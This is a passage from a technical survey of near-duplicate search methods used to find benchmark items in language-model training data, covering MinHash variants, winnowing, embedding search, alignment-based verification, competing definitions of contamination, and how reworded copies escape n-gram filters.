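A low soft cutoff produces many false candidates. BayesLSH, the method that Satuluri and Parthasarathy introduced, discards most of them after looking at only a small part of each signature. It compares the hashes of a candidate pair in batches. Suppose $m$ of the first $n$ hashes agree. If $p(s)$ is the distribution of similarities that the searcher assumes beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the updated distribution

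$$p(s \mid m, n) \propto s^m (1-s)^{n-m}\, p(s).$$

The program uses this to compute the probability that the similarity is at least $t$. If the probability is below a small number $\varepsilon$, the program drops the pair. Otherwise, it compares another batch.

Suppose $t = 0.8$, $\varepsilon = 0.03$, the first batch has 32 hashes, and all similarities are initially assumed to be equally likely. A pair that agrees on 21 hashes has a 2.2% chance of reaching 0.8, so the program drops it. A pair that agrees on 22 has a 5.1% chance, so the program keeps it. Most unrelated pairs fall far below this minimum, since a pair with a similarity of 0.3 agrees on only about ten hashes. The program can compute the minimum for each batch in advance and store it in a table, so it does no probability calculations during the search.

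The limit $\varepsilon$ applies to the chance that a dropped pair was a match, given its hashes and the assumed distribution, not to the share of true matches lost. A pair with a similarity of exactly 0.8 has a 4% chance of 21 or fewer agreements in the first batch, and later batches add to the risk of dropping it. In the experiments, with $\varepsilon$ at 0.03, recall was generally 97% or more. In a typical case, BayesLSH had dropped 80% of the candidates after examining 8 bytes of hashes per pair and 99.98% after 32 bytes. Searches usually ran 2 to 20 times faster. A simpler version, BayesLSH-Lite, computes the exact similarity of the surviving pairs, which removes the estimation error from the final decision but can't bring back a dropped pair.

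### A short question in a long page

Suppose a 2,000-word page contains an exact copy of a 20-word question. If no run of three words repeats, the question has 18 trigrams and the page has 1,998. The page contains all 18, so the Jaccard similarity is

$$\frac{18}{1{,}998} = 0.009.$$

With 16 bands of 4, the chance that this pair becomes a candidate is about one in ten million. A second run wouldn't help, because the pair's similarity is too low. At a Jaccard cutoff of 0.8, the longest passage that can contain an exact copy of this question and still match has 22 trigrams, or 24 words, so any page with more than four words around the question misses the cutoff.

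The containment of the question in the page is 1, however long the page is. Zhu and colleagues built an index that searches by containment but still uses MinHash. If the query has $q$ elements, the other set has $x$, and the containment of the query is $t$, then

$$s = \frac{t}{x/q + 1 - t}.$$

A containment cutoff therefore converts to a Jaccard cutoff once both set sizes are known. Because set sizes vary, the index partitions the sets by size and uses the largest size in each partition as $x$. This gives the lowest Jaccard cutoff that any set in the partition could need, so the conversion itself loses no matches.

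The conversion lets in false candidates among the smaller sets in a partition. With a containment cutoff of 0.8 and a partition that holds sets of up to 1,998 trigrams, a 20-word passage qualifies if it contains as little as 1.4% of the question's trigrams, so one shared trigram is enough. If the partition stops at 36 trigrams, the passage must contain at least 53%. With its default of 32 partitions, the index answered queries on 262 million sets in under three seconds. Those sets were columns from web tables, but their sizes varied as widely as the lengths of web pages do.

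Even this index can miss exact copies when the lengths are very different, because it still depends on two minima agreeing. Zhu and colleagues used 256 hash functions. The most permissive way to use them is to treat each hash as its own band. The 20-word question in the 2,000-word page would then be found with probability $1 - (1 - 0.009)^{256}$, or 0.90, so the index would still miss about one such copy in ten.

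Another repair is to compare the question with passages of the page instead of the whole page. Peng, Wang and Deng (2023), in *Near-Duplicate Sequence Search at Scale for Large Language Model Memorization Evaluation*, do this for every passage above a minimum length, wherever it begins and ends. A 2,000-word page has nearly two million passages of at least 20 words, too many to store separately. But most neighbouring passages have the same minimum. For each hash function, the program finds the word with the smallest number on the page. Every passage that includes this word has the same minimum, so one entry in the index covers them all. The program then splits the page at that word and repeats the procedure on each side, stopping when a piece is shorter than the minimum length $t$. For a page of $n$ different words, the average number of entries is

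$$2\,\frac{n+1}{t+1} - 1,$$

or about 190 for this page.

The index is still large, at about 100 gigabytes per hash function for the Pile, an 825-gigabyte training corpus, with a minimum length of 100 tokens. At that size, 32 functions would need about 3.2 terabytes. Peng and colleagues searched a smaller corpus, OpenWebText, for 100 texts written by a language model. They found no passage with a Jaccard similarity of 1 to any of them, but an average of 13 passages per text at 0.7 or above. The search compares sets of single tokens, so it ignores word order within each passage.

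Containment also depends on which text's size is the denominator. *INFUSER* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) searched about 2.15 million training samples for 800 benchmark questions and 12,260 textbook excerpts. It used 13-word runs, 128 hash functions and a Jaccard cutoff of 0.8, followed by a containment search with the index of Zhu and colleagues. Neither search found a match, but the containment result means only that no training sample was at least 80% contained in a question or an excerpt. That doesn't rule out a sample that contains a whole question followed by a long worked solution, because most of that sample would lie outside the question.

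Chen and colleagues also calculated containment from the MinHash estimate instead of the texts, which is very imprecise when lengths differ greatly. With 128 hashes and the 20-word question in the 2,000-word page, the estimated containment is 0 if no hashes match, 0.87 if one matches, and 1.72 if two match, which is impossible. Counting the candidates' shared n-grams directly would avoid this and takes very little time for a short list.

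### Winnowing

An index of every n-gram in a corpus can be much larger than the corpus itself. Winnowing, a method that Schleimer, Wilkerson and Aiken (2003), in *Winnowing*, developed for detecting plagiarism, keeps only a sample of the n-grams but guarantees that any sufficiently long shared run will leave a trace. It works as follows:

1. Compute a hash for every run of $k$ words, in the order in which the runs occur.
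2. Slide a window over this sequence, covering $w$ consecutive hashes at a time.
3. In each window, keep the smallest hash, or the rightmost one if there is a tie. The hashes kept are the text's fingerprints.

Two texts that share a run of $k + w - 1$ words also share the $w$ consecutive hashes that fill one window. The program therefore picks the same hash from that window in both texts, regardless of the surrounding text. With $k = 5$ and $w = 9$, any shared run of 13 words leaves a common fingerprint. If the hashes behave like random numbers, the program keeps about $2/(w+1)$ of them, or one in five.

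A simpler method is to keep every hash that is divisible by 5. This also keeps one in five hashes, but it doesn't guarantee that a given passage will have any. A run of 13 words contains nine 5-grams, and the chance that none of their hashes is divisible by 5 is $0.8^9$, or 13%. When Schleimer and colleagues tried this type of sampling on web pages, they found stretches much longer than an average page with no fingerprints.

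Winnowing works for questions inside long pages because the number of fingerprints grows with the text, so each part of a page has its own. However, it can miss edited copies. With these settings, a shared run of 5 to 12 words does not always produce a shared fingerprint, and a shorter run never does. The search therefore misses a copy in which every fifth word has been changed, even though 80% of the wording remains. Stock phrases can also produce shared fingerprints, so matches still need verification, for example by checking whether several fingerprints occur in the same order in both texts.

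### Searching by embedding

The filters described so far rely on shared words or fragments. An embedding filter compares vectors that represent meaning, so it can find a rewording that shares almost no words or fragments with the original. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (2025), on a language model for computer security, describes a search that uses both approaches. It first looks for exact matches and for overlapping runs of eight tokens, flagging an item if more than half of its tokens align with a piece of training text. It then searches for each item in an embedding index of the training corpus, which could find copies that the first stage missed.

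An embedding filter has no counterpart to the q-gram lemma, so no formula gives a cosine cutoff that is sure to keep every rewording. The searcher also has to split long pages before computing the vectors, because a single question may barely affect the vector for a whole page.

Comparing every item with every vector also takes a lot of computation when each vector has hundreds of numbers. Most large searches therefore look for approximate nearest neighbours, which are probably, but not certainly, the closest vectors. A common type of index groups the vectors into partitions, each with a central point. For each query, the program finds the nearest central points and searches only their partitions. It misses any match that lies just over the border in a partition it doesn't search.

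*SieveIVF* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on four collections from Tencent, each with about ten million embeddings of images such as web pages and tables. Each index had 2,400 partitions, and the standard search covered 90 of them, or a little under 4% of the vectors. The researchers compared every query with every vector to find the query's ten nearest neighbours above the similarity cutoff. In three collections, the first eight partitions contained between 99.77% and 99.95% of these neighbours. In the collection of tables, the first eight contained 93.76% and the first 16 contained 98.31%.

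Their own method stops the search for a query after several partitions in a row produce nothing above the cutoff. Stopping after eight made the search 4.1 to 7.6 times faster and lowered recall by 0.03 to 1.13 percentage points. Stopping after two lowered recall by 7 points on the tables. Using a quicker, approximate method to assign vectors to partitions put up to 15% of them in the wrong partition, which increased the recall losses from early stopping by as much as 2.9 points.

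These recall figures cover at most ten neighbours per query, because the index returns no more than ten. If a question has 100 copies in the corpus, the search misses at least 90 of them, even if its measured recall is 100%. The number of neighbours above a cutoff varies greatly between datasets, so a fixed limit that works for one can miss many neighbours in another.

Hu and colleagues accept such losses because their purpose is to remove duplicates, and a missed pair only leaves some repetition in the data. Many missed pairs were also still connected indirectly. For a sample of images, the results directly included only 3.5 to 8.3% of the pairs that a more exhaustive method had found, but when they linked neighbours of neighbours into groups, 95 to 100% of those pairs ended up together. A benchmark searcher could similarly try starting a new search from each copy found, although this can't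 help if the first search finds none.

### The Beam pipeline

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter that combines several of these methods. Beam is a language model with 501 billion parameters and publicly available weights. For post-training, the later stage in which the model learns to carry out tasks, the company compared each new training sample with a shared collection of earlier samples and test questions. It represented each text as a set of character 7-grams, used MinHash and LSH to find candidate pairs, and then computed the exact Jaccard similarity of each pair. The decision cutoff was 0.95 for two training samples and 0.80 if either text belonged to an evaluation.

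The exact calculation ensures that every reported pair has the required similarity, but it can't recover pairs that the hashing missed, as Reflection AI acknowledges. The description omits the number of bands and rows, so readers can't calculate how many pairs with a similarity of 0.80 the search would miss. Reflection AI also warns that paraphrases, translations and short questions inside much longer documents can have low Jaccard similarity.

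The filter can also miss short questions with small changes. Changing "ten" to "twenty" in "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers" leaves 30 shared 7-grams out of 49, a similarity of 0.61, so a cutoff of 0.80 would reject the pair. The same change in the middle of a 400-character problem gives a similarity of 0.95, well above the cutoff.

For pretraining, where documents are often long, Reflection AI used containment instead. It removed a document if it contained at least 30% of the distinct 13-token runs of any test question. A 100-token question has 88 such runs, so a document needs 27 of them to be removed, and an unbroken copy of 39 tokens is enough. A 20-token question has only eight runs, and one edit near the middle changes all of them.

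## What the second stage accepts as a copy

Beam's 30% rule is one way to decide what counts as a copy. Other developers treat a single shared string as enough, require an ordered match, or ask a language model to judge. On the same corpus, one published rule found no copies of a benchmark while another found many.

### One shared string

In 2020, OpenAI checked GPT-3 for contamination by flagging any test item that shared a run of words above a set length with the training data. *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models* (2024) gives this length as 13 words. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) says it ranged from 8 to 13, depending on the benchmark. For GPT-4, OpenAI instead drew three random 50-character strings from each item and searched for them in the training data.

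Both rules require the wording to match exactly, but only over a short stretch of text. Suppose the corpus contains half of a long reading passage, but not the question that goes with it. Each of the GPT-4 rule's three random strings has about an even chance of falling in that half, so the rule flags the item about seven times in eight. The GPT-3 rule flags it almost every time. In Singh and colleagues' overview, the GPT-3 rule flagged 89 to 93% of the items in DROP and PIQA, a benchmark on everyday physical reasoning.

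Yet both rules miss lightly reworded copies. Fifty characters are about nine English words, so a copy with every ninth word changed shares no 50-character string with the original. Very short items may be impossible to match. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) gives the example of SST-2, a sentiment benchmark in which many sentences have fewer than eight words and therefore no 8-gram.

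### The share of an item in the corpus

Later rules measure how much of an item the corpus contains. For PaLM, Google's researchers flagged an item if at least 70% of its 8-grams occurred in the training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a two-stage version. A training document that shares an 8-gram with an item becomes a candidate, and the tool decon then scores it. The developers removed the 88,625 documents that scored 0.85 or higher, and acknowledge that the search misses paraphrased and translated items.

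Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, applied a rule of this type to about 35 terabytes of text. Their search engine finds exact strings using an index less than half the size of the corpus. They took a 50-character string from each question at every word and calculated the share that occurred anywhere in the corpus:

$$\eta = \frac{\text{strings found at least once}}{\text{strings in the question}}.$$

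They called an item clean if this share was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious if it was in between. Meta's researchers had used the same two thresholds for Llama 2.

A 100-word question in which every word has five letters has 92 such strings, and changing a word in the middle destroys nine of them. With two changed words, 80% of the strings remain and the question still counts as dirty. A third change makes it suspicious. Nine well-spaced changes leave 12% of the strings, so the question counts as clean even though 91 of its 100 words are unchanged.

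Xu and colleagues checked samples of benchmark items against DCLM-baseline, a 17-terabyte web corpus. They classed as dirty 27.7% of the items from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering many subjects, and 40.1% of those from the reading benchmark SQuAD. For reading benchmarks, however, they searched for the passage rather than the question. SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia, so a corpus could contain many of them without including any SQuAD questions.

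The researchers then had a language model classify what the matching documents contained. In DCLM-baseline, 82.6% of the dirty items appeared with their answers in the benchmark's own format, and another 2.1% appeared with the answer reworded. For 10.9%, the question appeared without its answer, compared with 30.2% in a web crawl from January 2025. Between 1 and 3% were false positives, mostly very short questions such as "Where do you buy vegetables?", which matched a page of unrelated sentences.

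### Mismatches and alignment

A changed word splits one long match into two shorter ones. For Llama 2, Meta's researchers therefore let a match continue across up to four mismatched tokens. The program starts from an exact run, compares the tokens that follow it in both texts, and stops once it has used up the four allowed mismatches.

Singh and colleagues found that allowing mismatches made little difference. They ranked the items of each benchmark from least to most contaminated, once allowing up to five mismatches and once allowing none. The correlation between the two rankings was at least 0.978 on every benchmark. They suspect this is because the method handles only substitutions. An inserted word shifts every later token to the right, so the program compares each one with the wrong token.

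Local alignment can handle insertions and deletions too. The best-known method, Smith-Waterman, adds points for matching characters and subtracts points for mismatches and gaps. It finds the two stretches, one from each text, that align with the highest score, wherever they are. This suits a question inside a long page, but like any alignment it is practical only for candidate pairs.

### FindMyText

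Olsen, Lison and colleagues (2026), in *FindMyText*, developed a faster method that approximates local alignment. It works in four steps:

1. Select fingerprints from the 5-word runs in every text by winnowing, with a window of six. Any ten consecutive words that two texts share then leave a common fingerprint. An index records where each fingerprint occurs.
2. Select the documents that share at least a minimum number of different fingerprints with the query, regardless of position.
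3. For each shared fingerprint $h$, subtract its position in the query from its position in the document. This gives the offset $\delta(h) = p_d(h) - p_q(h)$.
4. Link two shared fingerprints if they are close together in the query and have nearly the same offset:

$$|p_q(h_i) - p_q(h_j)| \le \tau_{\text{pos}} \quad\text{and}\quad |\delta(h_i) - \delta(h_j)| \le \tau_{\text{off}}.$$

The score is the number of fingerprints in the largest linked group, or chain. Chains below a minimum size don't count. In the experiments, both limits were 30, with positions measured in characters.

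Suppose three fingerprints are at characters 100, 120 and 145 of the query and at 5,100, 5,122 and 5,147 of a page. Their offsets are 5,000, 5,002 and 5,002, so they form a chain of three. If another page has the same fingerprints at 5,600, 5,122 and 5,300, the offsets are 5,500, 5,002 and 5,155, and no two link. The plain count of shared fingerprints is three for both pages.

A longer copied passage should produce a longer chain, so the decision cutoff has to depend on length. If a passage has $T$ characters and a share $\epsilon$ of its words has changed, Olsen and colleagues expect about

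$$N = \frac{2}{w+1}\,(1-\epsilon)^k \left(\frac{T}{5.5} - k + 1\right)$$

shared fingerprints. Here $k$ is the number of words in a run, $w$ is the window, and 5.5 is the average length of an English word including the space. The last factor is the number of runs in the passage, the middle one is the share that survives the changes, and the first is the share that winnowing keeps. An unaltered passage of 1,000 characters should produce about 51 shared fingerprints, and one with 5% of its words changed about 39. For a 20-word question, the expected number is between four and five even without changes. The program converts the chain length into a score between 0 and 1, in which a chain of the expected length gets 0.5.

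Olsen and colleagues tested the method on Wikipedia articles, research papers and 171 million web pages. For each corpus, they made 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative queries. Each positive query contained a fragment of a corpus document, surrounded by unrelated text. They altered the fragment, for example by changing capitalisation, breaking words or adding stray page headers, until its alignment score was just above 1,000, equivalent to about half a page. To make a negative query, they took a whole document and shuffled its parts, paraphrased them or inserted short standard phrases until the alignment score fell below 100. At that score, the two texts share no stretch longer than one or two sentences.

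The table shows the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive query scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. BM25 is a search-engine formula that weights rare shared words more heavily.

| Method | Wikipedia | Research papers | Web pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of fingerprints | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Number of shared fingerprints | 0.748 | 0.364 | 0.831 |
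| MinHash with LSH | 0.357 | 0.279 | 0.691 |
| BM25 | 0.293 | 0.019 | 0.497 |
| Embeddings | 0.000 | not tested | not tested |

The plain count did worse than guessing on research papers because a long paper, even after shuffling, often shares more fingerprints with the original than half a page of copied text does. Chains distinguish shuffled papers from copied text almost perfectly, but they are less reliable for shorter passages. When the positive fragments had alignment scores of about 500, the AUC for chains was still 0.969 to 0.987, but finding 99% of the positives meant accepting almost all the negatives. Many benchmark questions are shorter than these fragments.

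These results also depend on treating shuffled and paraphrased texts as negatives. That choice suits Olsen and colleagues, who want to find reused wording for purposes such as copyright checks, since copyright protects expression rather than ideas. Many contamination auditors would want to find these texts, so for them an AUC of 0.999 partly measures how reliably the method rejects copies they are looking for. Such an auditor could keep the first stage, which ignores position and so can pass a shuffled copy, and replace the chain rule with a different verifier. The researchers also made every negative query from a document in the corpus, so the test doesn't measure how often unrelated text produces a chain by chance.

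### A language model as judge

A language model can accept a pair with almost no wording in common. Spiesberger and colleagues told theirs to accept a training example if it states the same task as the test item, states a broader task that includes it, or supplies the insight needed to solve it. They compared its decisions with their own labels for 190 pairs. The model accepted at least 96% of the pairs they had labelled exact or equivalent, but among pairs labelled as subsets it missed 30.4% of those from CodeForces and 16.5% of those from MBPP, a set of short Python problems.

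They then applied the string rules to the duplicates the model had confirmed. The GPT-3 rule detected 6.1% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.1% of the MBPP duplicates, and the GPT-4 rule detected 6.5% and 0.3%. Combining all the methods they tried, including the full procedures used for two recent models, raised the shares to only 10.9% and 0.6%.

The duplicates in this test include broader problems and examples that supply only the insight. Someone with a narrower definition of a copy would say the string rules were right to reject many of them, so these figures don't measure how often the rules miss copies in the ordinary sense.

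### Competing definitions of a copy

Cheng and colleagues note that the field has no unified definition of contamination. Researchers disagree about how closely a text must resemble an item, and about whether resemblance is the right test at all. The question "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?" illustrates the main positions.

Angulo and colleagues count any text derived from the benchmark item, whatever its form. They ask whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. If someone reworded the test question as "Add the ten smallest odd positive integers", the answer is yes. This definition identifies a remedy, but a similarity search can't establish where a text came from. Two teachers could write the same question independently, and the search would return both.

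Spiesberger and colleagues count an equivalent problem as a copy, whatever its origin, if learning to solve the training example would be enough to solve the test item. A proof that the first $n$ odd numbers add up to $n^2$ would therefore count. They use this standard because of how such copies affect scores. Training on exact or reworked copies of half of the MuSR mysteries raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points on both halves. Training on corpus texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates barely changed it.

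The results on other benchmarks are less clear. Reworked copies of ZebraLogic puzzles hardly helped, and one combination of changes lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Reworked copies of MBPP problems raised scores on MBPP, but they also raised those on HumanEval, a different programming benchmark, from 55.3% to 67.0%. A gain that carries over to another benchmark looks more like ordinary learning, which is a reason not to delete the texts that produced it.

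A training text may reuse a benchmark question's template with new numbers. For example, "What is the sum of the first twenty odd numbers" has a different answer from the original question. Xin does not count such a text as contamination, because many mathematics corpora reuse a small number of templates and removing every variant would also remove legitimate exercises. Spiesberger and colleagues' definition would often count the variant as contamination, since the same method solves both questions. Angulo and colleagues treat it as a separate problem, distributional contamination, in which a model recognises a familiar pattern instead of reasoning. To address this, they score the model on altered versions of the test items and report the difference in scores.

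The second stage can accept any text that teaches the solution. For example, a private medical benchmark may draw on published case reports. If the training data includes those reports, a model can recall the diagnosis even if it was never trained on the question. Angulo and colleagues call this derivative contamination and recommend checking the sources used to build a benchmark. Xin takes a narrower position, counting a text that reveals the solution to a particular test item but not one that only uses a related technique.

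This last definition, taken to its limit, counts all useful training data as contamination. Singh and colleagues point out that a model can't answer factual questions unless the facts are in its training data, and that any model that does better than chance must have learned from something in that data. The definition works for a benchmark meant to test reasoning from evidence, but not for one meant to test knowledge.

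### Cutoffs chosen by their effect on scores

Another approach is to let the scores decide. If a model does better on items with high overlap, the overlap counts as contamination, and if it does no better, the overlap is harmless. Singh and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure, ConTAM, for choosing the decision cutoff:

1. Give each test item a contamination score between 0 and 1, such as the share of its tokens that are in matched runs.
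2. For each possible cutoff, set aside the items that score above it and call the rest clean.
3. Subtract the model's accuracy on the clean items from its accuracy on the whole benchmark. The result is the estimated performance gain, or EPG.
4. Divide the EPG by a standard error and choose the cutoff with the highest result:

$$z = \frac{\text{EPG}}{\sigma/\sqrt{N}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of clean items and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores on the full benchmark. If the procedure flags a share $f$ of the items, the definition also gives

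$$\text{EPG} = f \times (\text{accuracy on flagged items} - \text{accuracy on clean items}),$$

so a few flagged items with very high accuracy have little effect.

Suppose a model answers 60% of 1,000 questions correctly. One cutoff flags 200 questions, and accuracy on the other 800 is 57%, so the EPG is 3 points and $z$ is 1.7. A lower cutoff flags 400 questions, and accuracy on the other 600 is 55%, so the EPG is 5 points and $z$ is 2.5. Of the two, the procedure selects the lower cutoff. If an even lower cutoff flags many questions that the model answers no more accurately than the rest, the EPG starts to fall.

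The test is conservative for any one cutoff. In the first case, an ordinary comparison of the 200 flagged questions with the 800 clean ones gives a $z$ of 3.9. But trying many cutoffs and keeping the best favours results inflated by chance, so an EPG reported from the same data will tend to be too high. Choosing the cutoff on half the items and measuring the gain on the other half would avoid this bias.

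Singh and colleagues used ConTAM to compare four ways of scoring overlap on 13 benchmarks and seven models, four from the Llama 1 family and three from the Pythia family. Counting only the longest match in each item worked best. It found a significant estimated performance gain (EPG) for 54 combinations of model and benchmark, compared with 33 to 37 for the other methods. The other methods add up all the matches in an item, so unrelated stock phrases from different documents can produce a high score. Short runs also worked better than long ones. On PIQA, shortening runs from 10 tokens to 8 raised the share of items with a match from 34% to 68%, and the EPG rose too. For the largest Llama model, the EPG reached 18 points on HumanEval and 25 on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

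The best cutoffs varied by benchmark, from about 0.05 on BIG-Bench Hard to 0.40 on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. They were usually close together for different models on the same benchmark. All are far below the 80% that Xu and colleagues required for a dirty item, and the two approaches can give opposite results. Xu and colleagues found no items from HumanEval, BIG-Bench Hard or HellaSwag (a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a text) that were dirty in the Pile. Singh and colleagues used the same corpus with cutoffs between 0.04 and 0.20 and found substantial contamination in all three. They also included the correct answer when searching for HellaSwag items, which may explain part of the difference for that benchmark.

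At a cutoff of 0.1, one shared run of eight tokens is enough to flag a 75-token question. One example is a word problem about assembling 57 toy cars and 73 motorcycles. Its longest match in the training data was "cars and 73 motorcycles", preceded by the number 84. Of the four Llama models, only the two larger ones solved the problem. Singh and colleagues think the match probably helped, though they admit that a single item isn't enough to establish this.

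Meta also chose cutoffs by their effect on scores. *Llama 2* (2023) tested minimum match lengths from 10 to 50 tokens and, for each benchmark, reported the longest at which contamination appeared to raise scores. For Llama 3, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Contamination Detection Methods in Large Language Models*, the researchers counted the tokens in each item that were part of matching 8-token runs. They then varied the share of such tokens required to flag an item, looking for the largest gain on each dataset, and concluded that contamination had affected PIQA and HellaSwag.

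The main objection to all these procedures is that items found in the corpus may simply be easier. Spiesberger and colleagues found that CodeForces problems with lower difficulty ratings were more likely to have a duplicate in the corpus, so a model could score higher on flagged problems than on clean ones even if it had never seen the duplicates. Common wording could have a similar effect. In *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, selecting training documents with word frequencies closer to those of the target benchmarks raised accuracy on them. An item in familiar language may therefore be both easier for a model and more likely to share an 8-token run with the corpus.

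Singh and colleagues acknowledge the problem and advise using ConTAM only to compare measures that plausibly detect contamination. They also suspect it affects HellaSwag and PIQA, where the model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability. Any familiar phrase in the correct option can raise that option's probability, even if the phrase comes from an unrelated document. Scoring the same items with a similar model trained on a different corpus would help distinguish contamination from a difference in difficulty, which should affect both models. Retraining without the matched text would test this more directly but require far more computation.

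The absence of a gain is just as hard to interpret. For the Pythia models, some settings flagged up to about 90% of the items in GSM8K, MATH or MBPP without any significant gain. The matches may have been irrelevant, or the models may have been too weak to benefit from them. If almost every item or almost none is flagged, the comparison has too few items on one side to detect an effect. Anyone cleaning a corpus before training has no scores yet, so they must take the cutoff from an earlier model, which may have benefited less from the same copies.

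## Reordered, paraphrased and renumbered copies

A two-stage search can miss an altered copy at either stage, depending on whether the copy differs from the original in word order, wording or numbers.

### One question, three alterations

The answer to "What is the sum of the first ten odd numbers?" is 100. The table compares this question with two that ask for the same sum and one that poses a different problem.

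| Version | Answer | Jaccard similarity, words | Jaccard similarity, trigrams | Longest shared run | Edit distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Of the first ten odd numbers, what is the sum" | 100 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6 words | 8 |
| "Add up 1, 3, 5 and so on through 19; what total do you get" | 100 | 0.04 | 0 | 1 word | 15 |
| "What is the sum of the first twenty odd numbers" | 400 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 7 words | 1 |

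The reordered version contains the same words as the original, so its bag distance is 0 and every word-level filter passes it, whatever the cutoff. An edit-distance verifier then counts eight edits, four to delete "what is the sum" from the front and four to insert it at the end, and rejects the copy if it allows only one or two. A filter that requires a shared run of eight words discards the copy before verification.

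The paraphrase shares only the word "what" with the original. A word filter would need a cutoff of about 0.04 to keep it. That is too low to be useful, because the filter would also keep "What is the capital of France", which scores 0.36 against the same item.

The "twenty" version is a different problem, but it scores 0.8, below the reordered copy and above the paraphrase. No cutoff on this similarity can keep both copies and exclude the "twenty" version. Trigram similarity ranks the reordered copy above the "twenty" version but gives the paraphrase a score of zero. Edit distance ranks the "twenty" version closest to the original.

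Reordering affects long items less. Swapping the two halves of a 100-word problem breaks only the 8-word runs that cross the middle, which are 7 of its 93. A filter that needs one shared run still passes the copy to the verifier. Cutting the problem into five 20-word blocks and rearranging them so that no two neighbours stay together leaves 65 of the 93 runs, or 69.9%, just below the 70% that the PaLM rule required. Swapping the halves affects an alignment verifier more, because it follows a single order through both texts and so can match only one of the halves.

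### Which stage loses which copy

The next table extends the comparison to translated items and to multiple-choice questions with shuffled answer options. Its entries are for passages that contain little besides the altered item.

| Alteration | Word-level filter | Filter on 8-word runs | Embedding filter | Alignment verifier | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clauses reordered | keeps | loses short items | usually keeps | often rejects | accepts |
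| Numbers changed | keeps | loses short items | keeps | accepts | depends on its instructions |
| Paraphrased | usually loses | loses | usually keeps | rejects | usually accepts |
| Translated | loses | loses | keeps if the model is multilingual | rejects | usually accepts |
| Answer options shuffled | keeps | loses if the question is short | usually keeps | depends on the length of the options | accepts |

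An example for the last row is "Which planet has the most moons" with the options A Mars, B Venus, C Saturn and D Earth. Reordering the options to Saturn, Earth, Mars and Venus leaves the same bag of words, but the longest shared run is now seven words (the question plus the letter A), so a filter on 8-word runs misses the copy. The edit distance is 4, one word substitution for each option.

Answer options can also cause false matches. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) gives two different group theory questions that both end with the options "True, True", "False, False", "True, False" and "False, True", in that order. Together with their letters, the options form a shared run of 12 words, so a 10-word rule would flag the pair. Searching for the question without its options avoids this error but makes short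 items even shorter.

### Rewording as a way past the filter

Yang and colleagues had a language model reword test questions, for example by changing the order of words or using synonyms. A program checked each result with a detector such as n-gram overlap and asked for another version if the detector still recognised the question. They then tested several detectors on questions from three subjects in MMLU. Each test used 100 pairs of an original and its reworded version and 100 random pairs. The researchers scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision $P$ and recall $R$:

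$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}.$$

The 10-word rule scored 0 on every set of reworded or translated questions, where guessing would score 0.5. This is partly because the procedure for making the copies allowed the researchers to discard any that n-grams could detect. Still, the result shows that a language model can easily produce copies that n-gram matching misses.

With a cosine cutoff of 0.5, an English embedding model scored 0.985 on reworded algebra and sociology questions and 0.805 on reworded US history questions. On Chinese translations of the same questions, it scored 0.179, 0.020 and 0. A multilingual model scored at least 0.939 on all three sets of translations, but only 0.111 on the reworded US history questions in English. No single cutoff suited all the subjects. A cutoff of 0.8 worked for algebra but would miss reworded sociology questions, while 0.4 would let through many unrelated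 algebra pairs.

Training on the reworded questions raised the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2's score on MMLU from 54.8% to 85.9%, or to 80.9% when the copies were in Chinese. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems, its score rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. In the MMLU experiments the model went through a copy of the whole test set 16 times, so these figures show the effect of extreme contamination rather than of a few stray copies.

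Yang and colleagues also looked for reworded items in real training sets, using embeddings to find the closest example and GPT-4 to judge it. They reported reworded versions of 21 of the 164 HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 examples that a language model wrote. In the MATH training set they found "How many positive 3-digit numbers are divisible by 11?", which rewords the test question "How many three-digit positive integers are multiples of 11?" The longest run of words the two questions share is "how many". They have five of 13 distinct words in common, a Jaccard similarity of 0.38, which is barely higher than the score of the unrelated question about France.

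They did not settle whether problems that differ only in their numbers count as copies. For example, a GSM8K test question about the ages of Emil, his father and his brother requires the same calculation as another question in the dataset about Diane, Alex and Allison, though the names, ages and clause order differ.

### Searching for similar words in the same order

A search can allow some rewording without giving up word order. Yoneda, Matsushita and colleagues (2026), in *SoftMatcha 2*, built one that covers 1.4 trillion tokens of web text and typically answers in under a tenth of a second. It uses a suffix array, a sorted index of every short run of tokens in the corpus, in which a program can quickly look up any exact phrase. Each word also has a vector, and words with related meanings have similar vectors. For the query "olympics gold medal", the search works as follows:

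1. List the words that are similar enough to "olympics", and keep those that occur in the corpus.
2. Extend each one with words similar to "gold", and keep only the phrases that occur in the corpus.
3. Do the same with "medal". The phrases that remain are the matches.

Discarding phrases at every step keeps the list manageable. With this and two related shortcuts, each extra word in the query multiplied the number of lookups by 2.3 on average, compared with 5.2 without them. In theory, under typical word statistics, a corpus ten times as large needs only four to five times as many lookups.

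If $c_i$ is the cosine between the $i$th words of the two phrases, their similarity is

$$1 - \log_\beta\Big(1 + \sum_i \big(\beta^{\,1-c_i} - 1\big)\Big), \qquad \beta = 10^4.$$

If only one word differs, the similarity is the cosine for that word. If several differ, it is close to the lowest of their cosines, with a small deduction for each of the other differing words. For "gold medal" and "bronze medals", the cosines are 0.63 and 0.85, and the similarity is 0.62. Inserted and deleted words reduce the similarity by a factor that depends on how informative they are, so a missing "the" lowers it only slightly.

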